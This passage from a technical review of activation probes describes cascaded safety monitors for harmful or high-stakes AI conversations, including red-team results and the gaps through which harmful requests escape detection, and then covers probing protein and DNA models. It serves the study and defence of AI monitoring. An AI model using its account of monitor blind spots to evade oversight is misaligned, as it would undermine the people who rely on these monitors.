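The compute saved therefore depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. When positives are rare and the probe escalates everything it classifies as positive, the escalation rate is close to the probe's false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable for a first filter, because their probes catch far more high-stakes conversations at those rates than at 1%. But at a 30% escalation rate, the cascade can reduce compute by a factor of at most about 3.3 compared with running the classifier on everything.

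A cascade that escalates positives can also miss cases at either stage. Suppose the probe passes on 95% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 90% of those. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 950 reach the classifier and it catches 855, so the cascade catches

$$0.95\times0.90 = 85.5\%$$

Of 1,000 harmful requests, the probe clears 50 and the classifier misses another 95. Even a perfect classifier could not raise the total caught above 95%, because it does not run on the requests that the probe clears. The two stages' false-positive rates also multiply, so the cascade raises fewer false alarms than the probe would alone. If the probe escalates 5% of harmless requests and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of those, the cascade wrongly flags only 0.1% of all harmless requests.

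With two thresholds, the probe can also flag requests by itself. Suppose 60% of harmful requests score above the upper threshold, 35% fall between the two, and 5% score below the lower one. If the classifier catches 90% of those in the middle, the cascade catches $60 + 0.9\times35 = 91.5\%$ of harmful requests. It still misses the 5% that score below the lower threshold.

### Routing scores near the median

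McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade for detecting high-stakes conversations that escalates the cases where the probe is uncertain. They ranked all conversations by the probe's score and sent the $k$% closest to the median to a language model. For those conversations, the final score was the average of the two:

$$s_{\text{final}} = \tfrac12\,(s_{\text{probe}} + s_{\text{classifier}})$$

All other conversations kept the probe's score. McKenzie and colleagues escalated scores near the median rather than near 0.5 because the probes were poorly calibrated and tended to underestimate the stakes, so a score of 0.5 did not mark the most uncertain cases. A monitor can also track the median of recent scores without labels. They also tried escalating the highest or lowest scores, and replacing the average with the maximum or with the language model's score alone. Escalating around the median and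 averaging worked most consistently.

A cascade that ran a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only 40% of conversations had about the same AUROC as running that model on all of them, with 40% of the computation. Most of the cascades also beat both the probe and the language model they combined, including some whose language model was worse than the probe. The cascade with the strongest classifier, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, came close to that classifier's performance with much less computation but did not exceed it. Averaging the probe with a prompted Gemma 3 1B made the cascade much worse than the probe alone.

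The median rule suits these tests because half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between the two classes. In real traffic, it would usually fall among the low-stakes conversations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations are high-stakes and the probe ranks all 10 in its top 100. Escalating the middle 20% would send the classifier the conversations ranked 401 to 600, which include none of the 10. McKenzie and colleagues also say they would not recommend this rule for deployment, but their reason is that they expect a real system to use a high-stakes label to trigger further checks, not as its final output.

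### The Gemini cascade

For their monitor of cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues searched for the best pair of thresholds. Their method starts by sending every request to the language model, then hands requests back to the probe from both ends of its ranking. Requests at the bottom become "harmless" and those at the top become "harmful". Handing back the $k$ lowest-scoring requests changes the total error by

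$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\ell_-^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\ell_-^{(i)}$ is the loss from calling request $i$ harmless and $\ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}$ is the loss from the language model's verdict. A similar sum covers the top of the ranking. At each step, the method takes requests from whichever end adds less error per call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the language model gets some requests wrong that the probe gets right. The lowest total error can therefore lie between using the probe for everything and using the language model for everything.

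Kramár and colleagues found such a point with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade deferred about 8% of requests to Flash and had a lower test error than Flash alone, at roughly 1/50 of the cost. The gain has to come from which requests the cascade deferred. The probe's weighted error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%, so deferring a random 8% would give an expected error of

$$0.92\times2.64\% + 0.08\times2.04\% \approx 2.59\%$$

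which is worse than Flash alone.

The cascade was much cheaper than running Flash on every request, but the reported figures are hard to reconcile. If all requests cost the same, deferring 8% of them would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on everything, not 1/50. An appendix gives a deferral rate of about 3% at the same operating point, which would make it 1/33. The deferred requests may have been shorter than average, which could explain the difference, since some test prompts had over 900,000 tokens.

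The evidence that it was also more accurate is weaker. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap for most of the compared settings. The uncertainty comes mainly from the probe, because training another 100 probes and choosing the best could give a noticeably different result. Kramár and colleagues also plotted test-data results for a range of thresholds, so the lowest point on the curve is probably somewhat optimistic.

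Cascades that used Flash as the second stage had lower error at every cost than those that used the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the cost estimate omitted Pro's reasoning tokens and so understated its cost.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described an Anthropic system that monitors conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If its linear probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the exchange as a possible positive and sends it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

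At each token, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one vector and takes a weighted sum. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, this probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers did worse. It beat a small language-model classifier and nearly matched the one based on Haiku 4.5, with all thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

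Training smooths the probe's scores with a rolling average over 16 tokens. Shorter and longer windows both gave worse results. The deployed version uses an exponential moving average instead, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires the server to store only one number between tokens.

The training loss lets the probe call the innocent opening of a harmful answer harmless. If $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score at token $t$, the loss is

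$$\mathcal L = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where BCE is the log loss for a single prediction, $y$ is the label of the exchange, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Cunningham and colleagues set $\tau = 1$.

Suppose an exchange has three tokens, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3. If the exchange is harmful, the first two tokens each have a log loss of 4.02 and the last has 0.05. An ordinary average would give a loss of 2.70, and training would push the probe to score the innocent opening as harmful. The softmax weights give the last token 99.8% of the total weight, so the loss is only 0.06 and training puts little pressure on the probe to raise the opening's scores. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.04, against 1.03 for an ordinary average. The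 weighting thus penalises an isolated false alarm more heavily, which suits a monitor that can stop an answer at any token. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both lowered it most.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system keeps the probe's score and combines it with the classifier's:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

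For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2 give a combined score of 0.75. With a final threshold of 0, the system would refuse, although the classifier alone would not.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one strategy got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Compute is relative to the previous generation:

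| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

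The formula for expected compute explains most of the difference between the two cascades. In the cascade of two language models, the first uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore uses $0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433$ of the compute needed to run the second model on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, or about one-eighth as much. The probe cascade uses about 43 times less compute than the single classifier, but a factor of three comes from replacing that classifier with a newer, more efficient one.

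The system refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalates. Its overall refusal rate is well below the original system's 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also refused fewer requests than the probe cascade. The probe cascade refuses 14 more requests per 100,000 than the cascade of two language models.

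The higher refusal rate also complicates the comparison of robustness, because a system can block more attacks by refusing more. The vulnerability counts are small, too. If the probe cascade were only as robust as the previous generation, we would expect 198,000 attempts to reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities. Assuming the attempts are independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the two intermediate systems' rate, the expected number is about 1.7, so finding one is unsurprising. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed four of the eight questions partway through the series. The results are good evidence that the probe made the system much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of robustness, but not that it made the system more robust.

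### Why different errors help

Two classifiers can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. Suppose their scores have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average score then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

If the errors are identical ($\rho=1$), averaging changes nothing. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, and with no correlation it falls by half.

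Cunningham and colleagues found that, on the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the scores of two language-model classifiers did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based classifier's also blocked more attacks than averaging the scores of the two language models, while using less compute. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the lower correlation, because the probe was more accurate than the language model it replaced in the pair.

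These gains apply only to cases that both stages score. If the probe only decides which cases reach the classifier, the cascade catches more harmful requests when both stages miss the same ones. Suppose the classifier alone would miss 10 of 100 harmful requests and the probe wrongly clears five. The cascade still catches 90 if the classifier would also have missed those five, but only 85 if it would have caught them all. A probe used as a filter therefore needs a very low threshold for passing cases to the classifier, even if its errors differ from the classifier's.

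Overlapping errors limit how much a cascade can improve accuracy, as shown by work on fast judges, which are not probes but small models that grade answers. In one comparison described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, language models repeated 96% of a fast judge's confident mistakes. Cascades of the two improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. That figure is an upper limit because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calculated such results with thresholds chosen after the fact. The survey also describes a fast judge that did little better than chance. Its cascade escalated 92% to 100% of cases, so it avoided almost no calls to the larger model.

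Escalating uncertain cases also wastes money if the larger classifier can't resolve them. A probe might give a score of 0.5 to two requests, one in a language the classifier handles well and the other in a code it can't decode. Only the first is worth escalating, but a rule based on uncertainty treats them the same. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second probe on the same activations, which predicts how much the verdict would improve if the classifier's score replaced the first probe's. On four safety datasets, escalating by this prediction did better than escalating by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets. It also found cases worth escalating in groups where the classifier was worse than the probe on average. The method calibrates the escalation threshold to give a probabilistic guarantee on either cost or safety performance.

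### Cascades made only of probes

The second stage can also be a more complex probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add squares, cubes and higher powers:

$$s_n = b + w\cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot h)^k$$

Here $n$ is the highest power used, up to five, and $R$ is the number of directions $u_{k,r}$ for each power, which they set to 64. Two directions are enough for the earlier four-point example, since $h_1h_2 = \tfrac14(h_1+h_2)^2 - \tfrac14(h_1-h_2)^2$.

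Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first and freeze it, then train the squared terms and freeze those, and so on for higher powers. Stopping after any power therefore leaves a working probe. When they trained all the terms together, the probes that stopped at a lower power were unreliable.

At run time, the probe adds one power at a time and stops as soon as its probability falls outside the range from $\tau$ to $1-\tau$. On the four points, the linear part gives a probability of 0.5, so the probe adds the squares, which determine the answer. If the linear part confidently misclassifies a prompt, the probe stops without adding the squares.

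Oldfield and colleagues tested the probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to mislead classifiers. The F1 scores on about 1,700 test prompts, in percent, were:

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial, all five powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
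| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe has the highest score in every row, but it beats the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. On Llama, a simpler probe that used only products of pairs scored higher still, at 84.78. Adding more powers did not always improve the score. All the probes in the table scored 9 to 14 points lower on the test prompts than on validation prompts taken from the training set, so the change of data affected scores far more than the shape of the probe did.

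With suitable values of $\tau$, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The increase is slight only relative to the size of the full polynomial. For Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 numbers per activation, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the full polynomial has about 1.4 million. If only 1% of prompts needed all five powers, the cascade would use, on average, more than three times as many parameters as the linear probe. Both probes need very little computation compared with a language model, so a developer who runs only probes has little need to stop early.

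All stages of such a cascade read the same activations, so they may share more mistakes than a probe and a separate language model would. These probes also average the activations over all tokens before scoring them, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Oldfield and colleagues consider their method compatible with a language model, which could serve as the last stage.

*D²-Monitor* (2026) applies a cascade of probes to diffusion language models, which produce text by refining it over many steps. A small probe scores every step. If too many scores are close to the decision boundary, the system passes the text to a larger probe. Because these uncertain steps tend to be consecutive, the larger probe reads only the shortest stretch of steps that contains them all.

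## Protein and DNA models: how their embeddings differ from language model states

Biologists train language models on protein and DNA sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string in which each letter stands for one of 20 common kinds. DNA is written with the letters A, C, G and T. A model learns to predict missing or upcoming letters in millions of natural sequences. Researchers then freeze it and train probes on its vectors, which they usually call embeddings, to predict properties such as a protein's melting temperature or whether a stretch of DNA starts a gene.

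Researchers use the same probes on protein and DNA models as on language models, but differences in the models and their data affect what the probes can detect and how the results can mislead.

### Alphabet, direction and labels

Most protein models treat each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, as one token. They therefore need only slightly more than 20 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the text model Llama (Hart, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*). A residue's identity carries at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits, a DNA letter at most 2 bits, and a Llama token at most about 15 bits.

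Memorising a label for each token is less of a concern with protein models because their alphabet is small. Hewitt and Liang's control task tested whether a probe could memorise an arbitrary tag for every word. A list of tags for amino acids would have only 20 entries, and it would help little in predicting most properties because the same amino acids occur in almost every protein. Recognising families of related proteins would help a probe more.

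Protein models also tend to be trained differently from today's text models. ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, learns like BERT, by filling in hidden tokens using the sequence on both sides. Some protein and DNA models instead predict each token only from the tokens before it. *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design* describes one for proteins, and *C3P* (2026) describes Evo, which learned to predict the next DNA letter in 80,000 genomes of bacteria and other simple organisms.

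The direction matters because proteins fold, so residue 10 may end up touching residue 200. The vector for residue 10 can depend on later residues in a masked model, but not in a left-to-right one. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, used linear probes to predict each residue's secondary structure, meaning whether it belongs to a helix, a strand or neither. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. ProGen2 Medium, a left-to-right model with 764 million parameters, scored 0.588, while the smallest ESM-2 model, a masked model with about 8 million, scored 0.635. ProGen2 Medium did better than all twelve other models on a task about whole proteins, predicting how brightly mutants of a fluorescent protein glow. This pattern fits the explanation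 based on direction, but the two model families also differ in architecture and training data.

In a left-to-right text model, the vector at the last token can summarise the entire text, because the next word may depend on any part of it. Masked training of a protein model only requires a residue's vector to help identify that residue, so no position has to summarise the whole protein. To predict a property of the whole protein, researchers usually average the vectors of all its residues. Averaging can hide the effect of a single mutation, just as it hid a few harmful tokens in a long prompt. However, attention spreads some of the mutation's effect to other residues' vectors.

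Many protein labels come from laboratory measurements. Joeres and colleagues use the measured brightness of about 54,000 mutants of a fluorescent protein and the melting temperatures of about 30,000 proteins from 13 species. Text labels often come from people or other models. GPT-4o, for example, labelled which conversations were high-stakes. Measured labels don't depend on a language model's judgement, but they contain experimental noise. Some text labels are also measurements, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's latitudes, and some protein labels are computed, such as secondary structure, which a program assigns from a protein's three-dimensional coordinates. Researchers can also make measured labels easier to predict by leaving out intermediate cases. Joeres and colleagues dropped the mutants of intermediate brightness to turn brightness into a yes-or-no label, much as McKenzie and colleagues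 dropped ambiguous conversations.

### Reading a protein's structure

Rives and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT-type model on 250 million protein sequences. According to the review *Generative models for protein sequence modeling*, they showed how informative its representations are by using them to predict secondary structure, contacts between residues, and remote homology (common ancestry between proteins whose sequences are no longer very similar).

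Two residues are in contact if they are close together in the folded protein. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, predicted contacts from attention maps instead of embeddings. Each attention head $k$ gives every pair of residues a weight $a^{(k)}_{ij}$, and logistic regression combines them:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,a^{(k)}_{ij}\Big)$$

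Most of the $w_k$ are zero. The weights were fitted on only 20 protein structures, according to a copy of the ESM code page on Ecosyste.ms. A protein of 300 residues has 38,226 pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart, so even 20 such proteins provide about 765,000 pairs, although pairs from the same protein are not independent.

This probe is linear in the attention weights but not in the activations, because attention multiplies the vectors of two residues to compute each weight. It resembles the structural probe for grammar, which also needs products of coordinates to describe a relation between two positions.

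With the largest models of the time, Rao and colleagues' method predicted contacts better than a leading method that infers them from sets of related sequences. The language models were trained only on sequences, and a probe with one weight per attention head could hardly have learned protein folding from 20 examples. The result is therefore good evidence that the attention maps themselves contain the contact information.

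It is less clear how much of this holds for unfamiliar proteins. Thorstenson (2026) tested two ways of reading contacts from protein models, and both lost 30 to 36 percentage points on test proteins screened for leakage. Thorstenson treats this loss as an upper limit on how much overlap with the models' pretraining data had inflated earlier results. Neither method found the contact signal in the two left-to-right models tested. This suggests contacts in attention maps may depend on training with context from both sides, but two models are too few to settle it.

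Probes on averaged embeddings can detect broader properties. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026), logistic regression on ESM embeddings separated human viral proteins from cellular ones with an AUROC of 0.967 to 0.997. The best baseline using only length or the frequencies of amino acids and amino-acid pairs reached 0.883. Much of the difference between the classes is therefore visible in the raw sequence, but the embeddings separate them better.

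### DNA models and the limits of averaging

Probes on DNA models work well for some properties and badly for others. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) compared logistic regression and MLP probes on frozen models, using several pooling rules, with models fine-tuned on the same tasks. For promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, the probes averaged 95% to 100% of the fine-tuned score for each of four models. For splice sites, where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of the copy, they averaged 60% to 88%.

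These percentages make weak probes look better than they are. On a balanced yes-or-no task, random guessing has an F1 of about 50%, so it would "recover" half the score of a perfect model. Most of the fine-tuned scores also came from other studies with different procedures. The most reliable comparison is therefore with the DNABERT-2 model that Datta and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, using the same data and pooling as the probe. For promoters, the probe's F1 was 94.8% and the fine-tuned model's was 97.2%. For the full splice-site task, the scores were 49.6% and 95.3%. For enhancers, which increase a gene's activity, the probe scored higher than the fine-tuned model.

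Datta and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that promoters depend on a sequence's general composition, while splice sites depend on exact letters at exact positions, which averaging can hide. Their evidence for the role of averaging is mixed. On HyenaDNA, a small DNA model, replacing the plain mean with an average that favours longer vectors raised the splice-site F1 only from 0.5240 to 0.5243. On two other models, averaging only the five longest vectors made the probe 1.24 times as sensitive to single-letter changes but did not close the gap in accuracy.

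None of these pooling rules learns which positions to weight, so the comparison doesn't include the attention probes that worked well on text. If the position of a possible splice site is known, a probe could also use the vector at that position without pooling. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that probes on single tokens might recover more.

A probe on a frozen model can sometimes predict the effects of local changes, such as mutations, nearly as well as a fine-tuned model. Datta and colleagues gave the probe four concatenated vectors: the pooled vectors before and after the mutation, the difference between them, and the absolute value of each entry in that difference. On mutations that may cause disease, the probe on DNABERT-2 scored 0.73 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.74. The subtraction may help because it cancels what the two sequences have in common.

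Researchers now use the same approach with Evo 2, a larger model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses linear probes on Evo 2 to look for antibiotic resistance and similar traits in DNA from mixed samples of microbes. *C3P* averages embeddings from the final layer for Evo and from layer 26 for Evo 2, as the models' developers did in their own tests.

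### The best layer of a protein model

Biologists have usually taken embeddings from the last layer. Joeres and colleagues tested this practice on 13 protein models and 15 tasks from 9 datasets. They fitted two probes to every layer, a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts from the ten nearest training examples. Three models could not produce vectors for the three tasks about single residues, which left 186 combinations of model and task. The last layer was best in 21% of these combinations with the linear probe and in 16% with the nearest-neighbour probe.

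The last layer is still better than a typical one. The models have between 6 and 36 layers, so if every layer were equally likely to perform best, the last would do so in only about 5% of cases. Joeres and colleagues chose the best layer using the same validation data on which they reported its score. The highest of 30 noisy scores will usually beat the last layer's score even if all the layers are equally good, so counting winners exaggerates the last layer's weakness. The size of the gain from using the best layer instead of the last matters more than the count. It reached 37% in some cases, but Joeres and colleagues describe it as often marginal.

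The shape of the curves is more informative. On tasks about single residues, such as secondary structure, scores rose through nearly all the layers. On tasks about whole proteins, they usually peaked somewhere between 10% and 90% of the model's depth and then declined. Joeres and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which also concerns single residues. Three experiments support them:

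- Linear probes for the hidden or next residue improved almost steadily with depth.
- After Joeres and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized ESM-2 model on six tasks, probes for those tasks generally improved with depth too.
- The same fine-tuning made the layers worse at predicting hidden residues.

The explanation does not account for differences among the whole-protein tasks. Probes for the effects of mutations often did best in early layers, while probes for a protein's fold did best in fairly late ones. Measures of the embeddings' geometry, such as how many dimensions they occupy, did not predict the best layer either, so researchers have to find it by testing.

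Joeres and colleagues built a tool for this, PLMSommelier. It probes every layer on 15% of the data, picks the earliest layer within 2% of the best score, and discards the layers after it, which made the saved models 42% smaller on average. The abstract says the tool identifies the best layer with about 98% accuracy. The experiments support the looser claim that 15% of the data is enough to find a layer with at least 95% of the best layer's performance, which is usually all a user needs.

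The choice of layer also affects comparisons between models. A benchmark such as *GENEB* (2026), which compares DNA models by fitting logistic regression to their frozen embeddings, could rank a model too low if it took the embeddings from an unsuitable layer.

Datta and colleagues have weaker evidence for their conclusion that splice sites are easier to detect from intermediate layers of the Nucleotide Transformer, another DNA model, than from its last layer. The F1 was 0.527 at layer 20 and about 0.52 at the last layer, a difference smaller than the standard deviation across runs (0.028). Their main comparison, which tried several pooling rules on the last layer, reached 0.687, so the choice of pooling may matter more here than the choice of layer.

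### Layers and modules in text models

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine text models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 24 classification tasks. They also examined eight points inside each layer, including the attention output, the feed-forward activations and the residual stream. At each point, they averaged the vectors over the text's tokens and fitted a logistic regression.

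Moving the probe from the end of the residual stream to 60% of the model's depth raised accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points on average, but lowered it by 1.1 points on the smallest Llama model. Moving it to a normalisation step at the same depth, just before the feed-forward block, raised accuracy by 2.44 points on average and by at least 2 points on every model. Choosing the best combination of layer and module for each model would have raised it by about 2.9 points.

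The normalisation step may help because it rescales each token's vector to roughly the same size before averaging. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their mean is $(50, 0.5)$, so the first token dominates. Dividing each vector by its root mean square gives $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, and a mean of $(0.71, 0.71)$, in which both tokens count equally. If this is the reason, the step should help less when a probe reads only one token.

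Odonnat and colleagues chose the module and the 60% depth after seeing the test results, so the gain on new tasks may be a little smaller. It is unlikely to disappear, because it was so consistent across models.

The two studies agree that the end of the residual stream is a poor default, but their designs limit further comparison:

| | Joeres and colleagues | Odonnat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
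| Models | 13 protein models, 9 of them trained on both sides | 9 text models, all left-to-right |
| Tasks | 12 on whole proteins, 3 on single residues | 24 on whole texts |
| Places probed | The output of every layer | Eight points in every layer |
| Best place chosen for | Each model and task | Each model, averaged over tasks |
| Usual depth of the best layer | 10–90% for whole proteins, near the end for residues | 50–70% |

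The narrower range for text is partly due to averaging. If one task is best at 20% depth and another at 90%, their average score may peak in between. The text study also had no tasks about single tokens, so it can't show whether token probes improve with depth as residue probes do. Neither study shows whether the normalisation step would help with proteins.

Fine-tuning did have the same effect on Joeres and colleagues' ESM-2 model and on an image model that Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned on a task unlike its original training. In both models, accuracy peaked in the middle layers before fine-tuning and rose steadily towards the last layer afterwards. A last layer that does poorly is therefore a sign of a mismatch between the original training and the task, for both protein and image data.

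### Protein and text models with the same architecture

Hart and colleagues compared the two domains more directly. They took four text architectures, BERT, ALBERT, T5 and XLNet, and the protein version of each, and ran 1,000 texts or 1,000 proteins through them. For each attention head, they approximated the score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ as a sum of three parts:

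$$a(i-j) + b(k_j) + c(q_i)$$

The first part depends only on the distance between the positions, the second on the content at $j$, and the third on the content at $i$. The ratio of the first part's variance to the second's indicates how much a head relies on distance rather than content.

In three of the four pairs, this ratio varied more in the protein model across inputs, heads and layers. For BERT, the variance across inputs was 0.49 for text and 1.26 for proteins. XLNet showed the opposite pattern, which Hart and colleagues attribute to its training, which shuffles the order of prediction.

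Hart and colleagues suggest that protein models need more flexible attention because so few amino acids have to express so many functions. They argue for this explanation but did not measure it. Text and proteins differ in many ways besides alphabet size, and they note that nobody can build artificial protein languages with other alphabets to test the explanation.

In their second experiment, they put an MLP probe on every layer of three protein models and stopped running the model at the first layer whose probe was confident enough. If no probe was, they used the prediction of the most confident one. On ESM-2, this raised F1 for predicting the type of reaction an enzyme catalyses by 2.85 percentage points over using the last layer, with 12.5% less computation. It also raised F1 for predicting a protein's biological role by 1.55 points and accuracy for predicting its location in the cell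 by 0.4 points. On secondary structure, it saved computation but lowered accuracy, in line with Joeres and colleagues' finding that residue-level tasks benefit from deeper layers.

An earlier study of text found that stopping early saved computation but reduced accuracy. Hart and colleagues didn't repeat that study, so the contrasting results come from different models, tasks and years. They also tried a range of confidence thresholds and reported the best results, which a user with one fixed threshold might not match. The measured difference in attention doesn't explain the gain, since they found no meaningful link between a layer's attention ratio and the decision to stop there.

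### Homology leakage

Proteins with a common ancestor, called homologs, tend to have similar sequences and functions. If homologs appear in both the training and test data, a problem called homology leakage, a probe can succeed by identifying a protein's family and predicting that family's typical label.

Suppose a dataset contains heat-resistant proteins from one family and heat-sensitive ones from another. A probe could score perfectly on a random split without picking up anything about heat resistance, then fail on a third family. For a numerical property, let a protein's value be $y = \mu_f + \varepsilon$, the average of its family plus an individual deviation. A probe that knows only the family averages has

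$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_f)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the variance is 4 between families and 1 within them, a probe that only predicts each family's average explains 0.8 of the total variance. On new families, the probe has no learned averages to use and does no better than a constant guess.

Random splits almost guarantee that a test protein has a relative in the training data. For example, if a family has five members and each has an independent 80% chance of going into the training data, a test protein has only a $0.2^4 = 0.16\%$ chance of having no relative there.

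To keep similar proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets, researchers measure sequence identity, the share of residues that match when two sequences are lined up. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) links every pair of proteins with more than 50% identity, divides the resulting network into clusters, and assigns whole clusters to training or test. It then deletes any training protein that still has a link to a test protein.

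They measured the effect on 11,059 short proteins that kill or inhibit bacteria. Probes on the frozen embeddings of ESM-C, a successor to ESM-2, predicted how much of each protein it takes to stop *E. coli* from growing. These are the average correlations between predicted and measured values over ten splits, with equal amounts of training data:

| Split | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
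| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Clusters from MMseqs2, a standard tool | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The MLP's lead shrank from 0.065 to 0.022 and then disappeared. The MLP probably led on the random split because it was better at exploiting related proteins, so that lead is weak evidence that the embeddings encode potency nonlinearly. A comparison of linear and nonlinear probes on proteins therefore needs a split by family.

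Within one random split, the MLP's correlation was 0.729 for test proteins with a training neighbour of at least 80% identity and 0.498 for those with no training neighbour above 50%. The second group had only 231 proteins, and unusual proteins may be harder to predict for other reasons. The MLP still led by 0.05 in that group, so leakage may not explain all of its advantage.

Hart and colleagues' results deserve the same caution. The two tasks on which ESM-2 gained most from using a middle layer instead of the last allowed up to 95% similarity between training and test proteins, while the task with the smallest gain allowed only 30%. The gains may come from middle layers being better at recognising protein families, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

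How much a stricter split lowers scores varies a great deal. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, the performance of every method tested, simple or deep, fell to chance on a stricter split. By contrast, *Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer*, which predicts where a chemical modification occurs on proteins, reports an AUROC of 0.913 on a random split and 0.906 after separating homologs. *mRNABench* tested three stricter splits on RNA tasks and found that none lowered scores on every task. Separating homologs had the largest effect on predictions of properties that related sequences share, such as a gene's function.

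A researcher can check for leakage before changing the split. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared all 486 test proteins with the training data and found that only 18 had over 30% sequence identity with a training protein, too few to explain its probes' scores.

Some datasets can't be split by family. The 54,000 fluorescent proteins, for example, are mutants of one protein and share 97% of their residues on average. A probe trained on them can rank further mutants of that protein, but we can't tell from its score how well it would do on a different protein. Joeres and colleagues found that a probe's success depended more on similar sequences in its own training data than on those in the language model's pretraining data.

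Shared wording causes the same kind of error in text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a probe trained to tell one memorised text from one control text was 100% accurate on every model, because it learned the tokens in those texts. Testing on texts absent from training removed that shortcut. Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset that stores each question in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. On a random split, a test question's closest match in training often had the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, well below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 56%.

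Biologists have a standard way to find related sequences, whereas no single measure detects a shared template, style or author in text. Text researchers often know which examples came from the same source, though, and can split the data by source. A shared template is usually an accident of how the dataset was built, but the function of one protein is real evidence about its relatives, and a user who studies only well-known families may want a probe to use that evidence. Lavertu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the sequence identity threshold so that test proteins are about as far from the training data as the proteins on which the probe will run.
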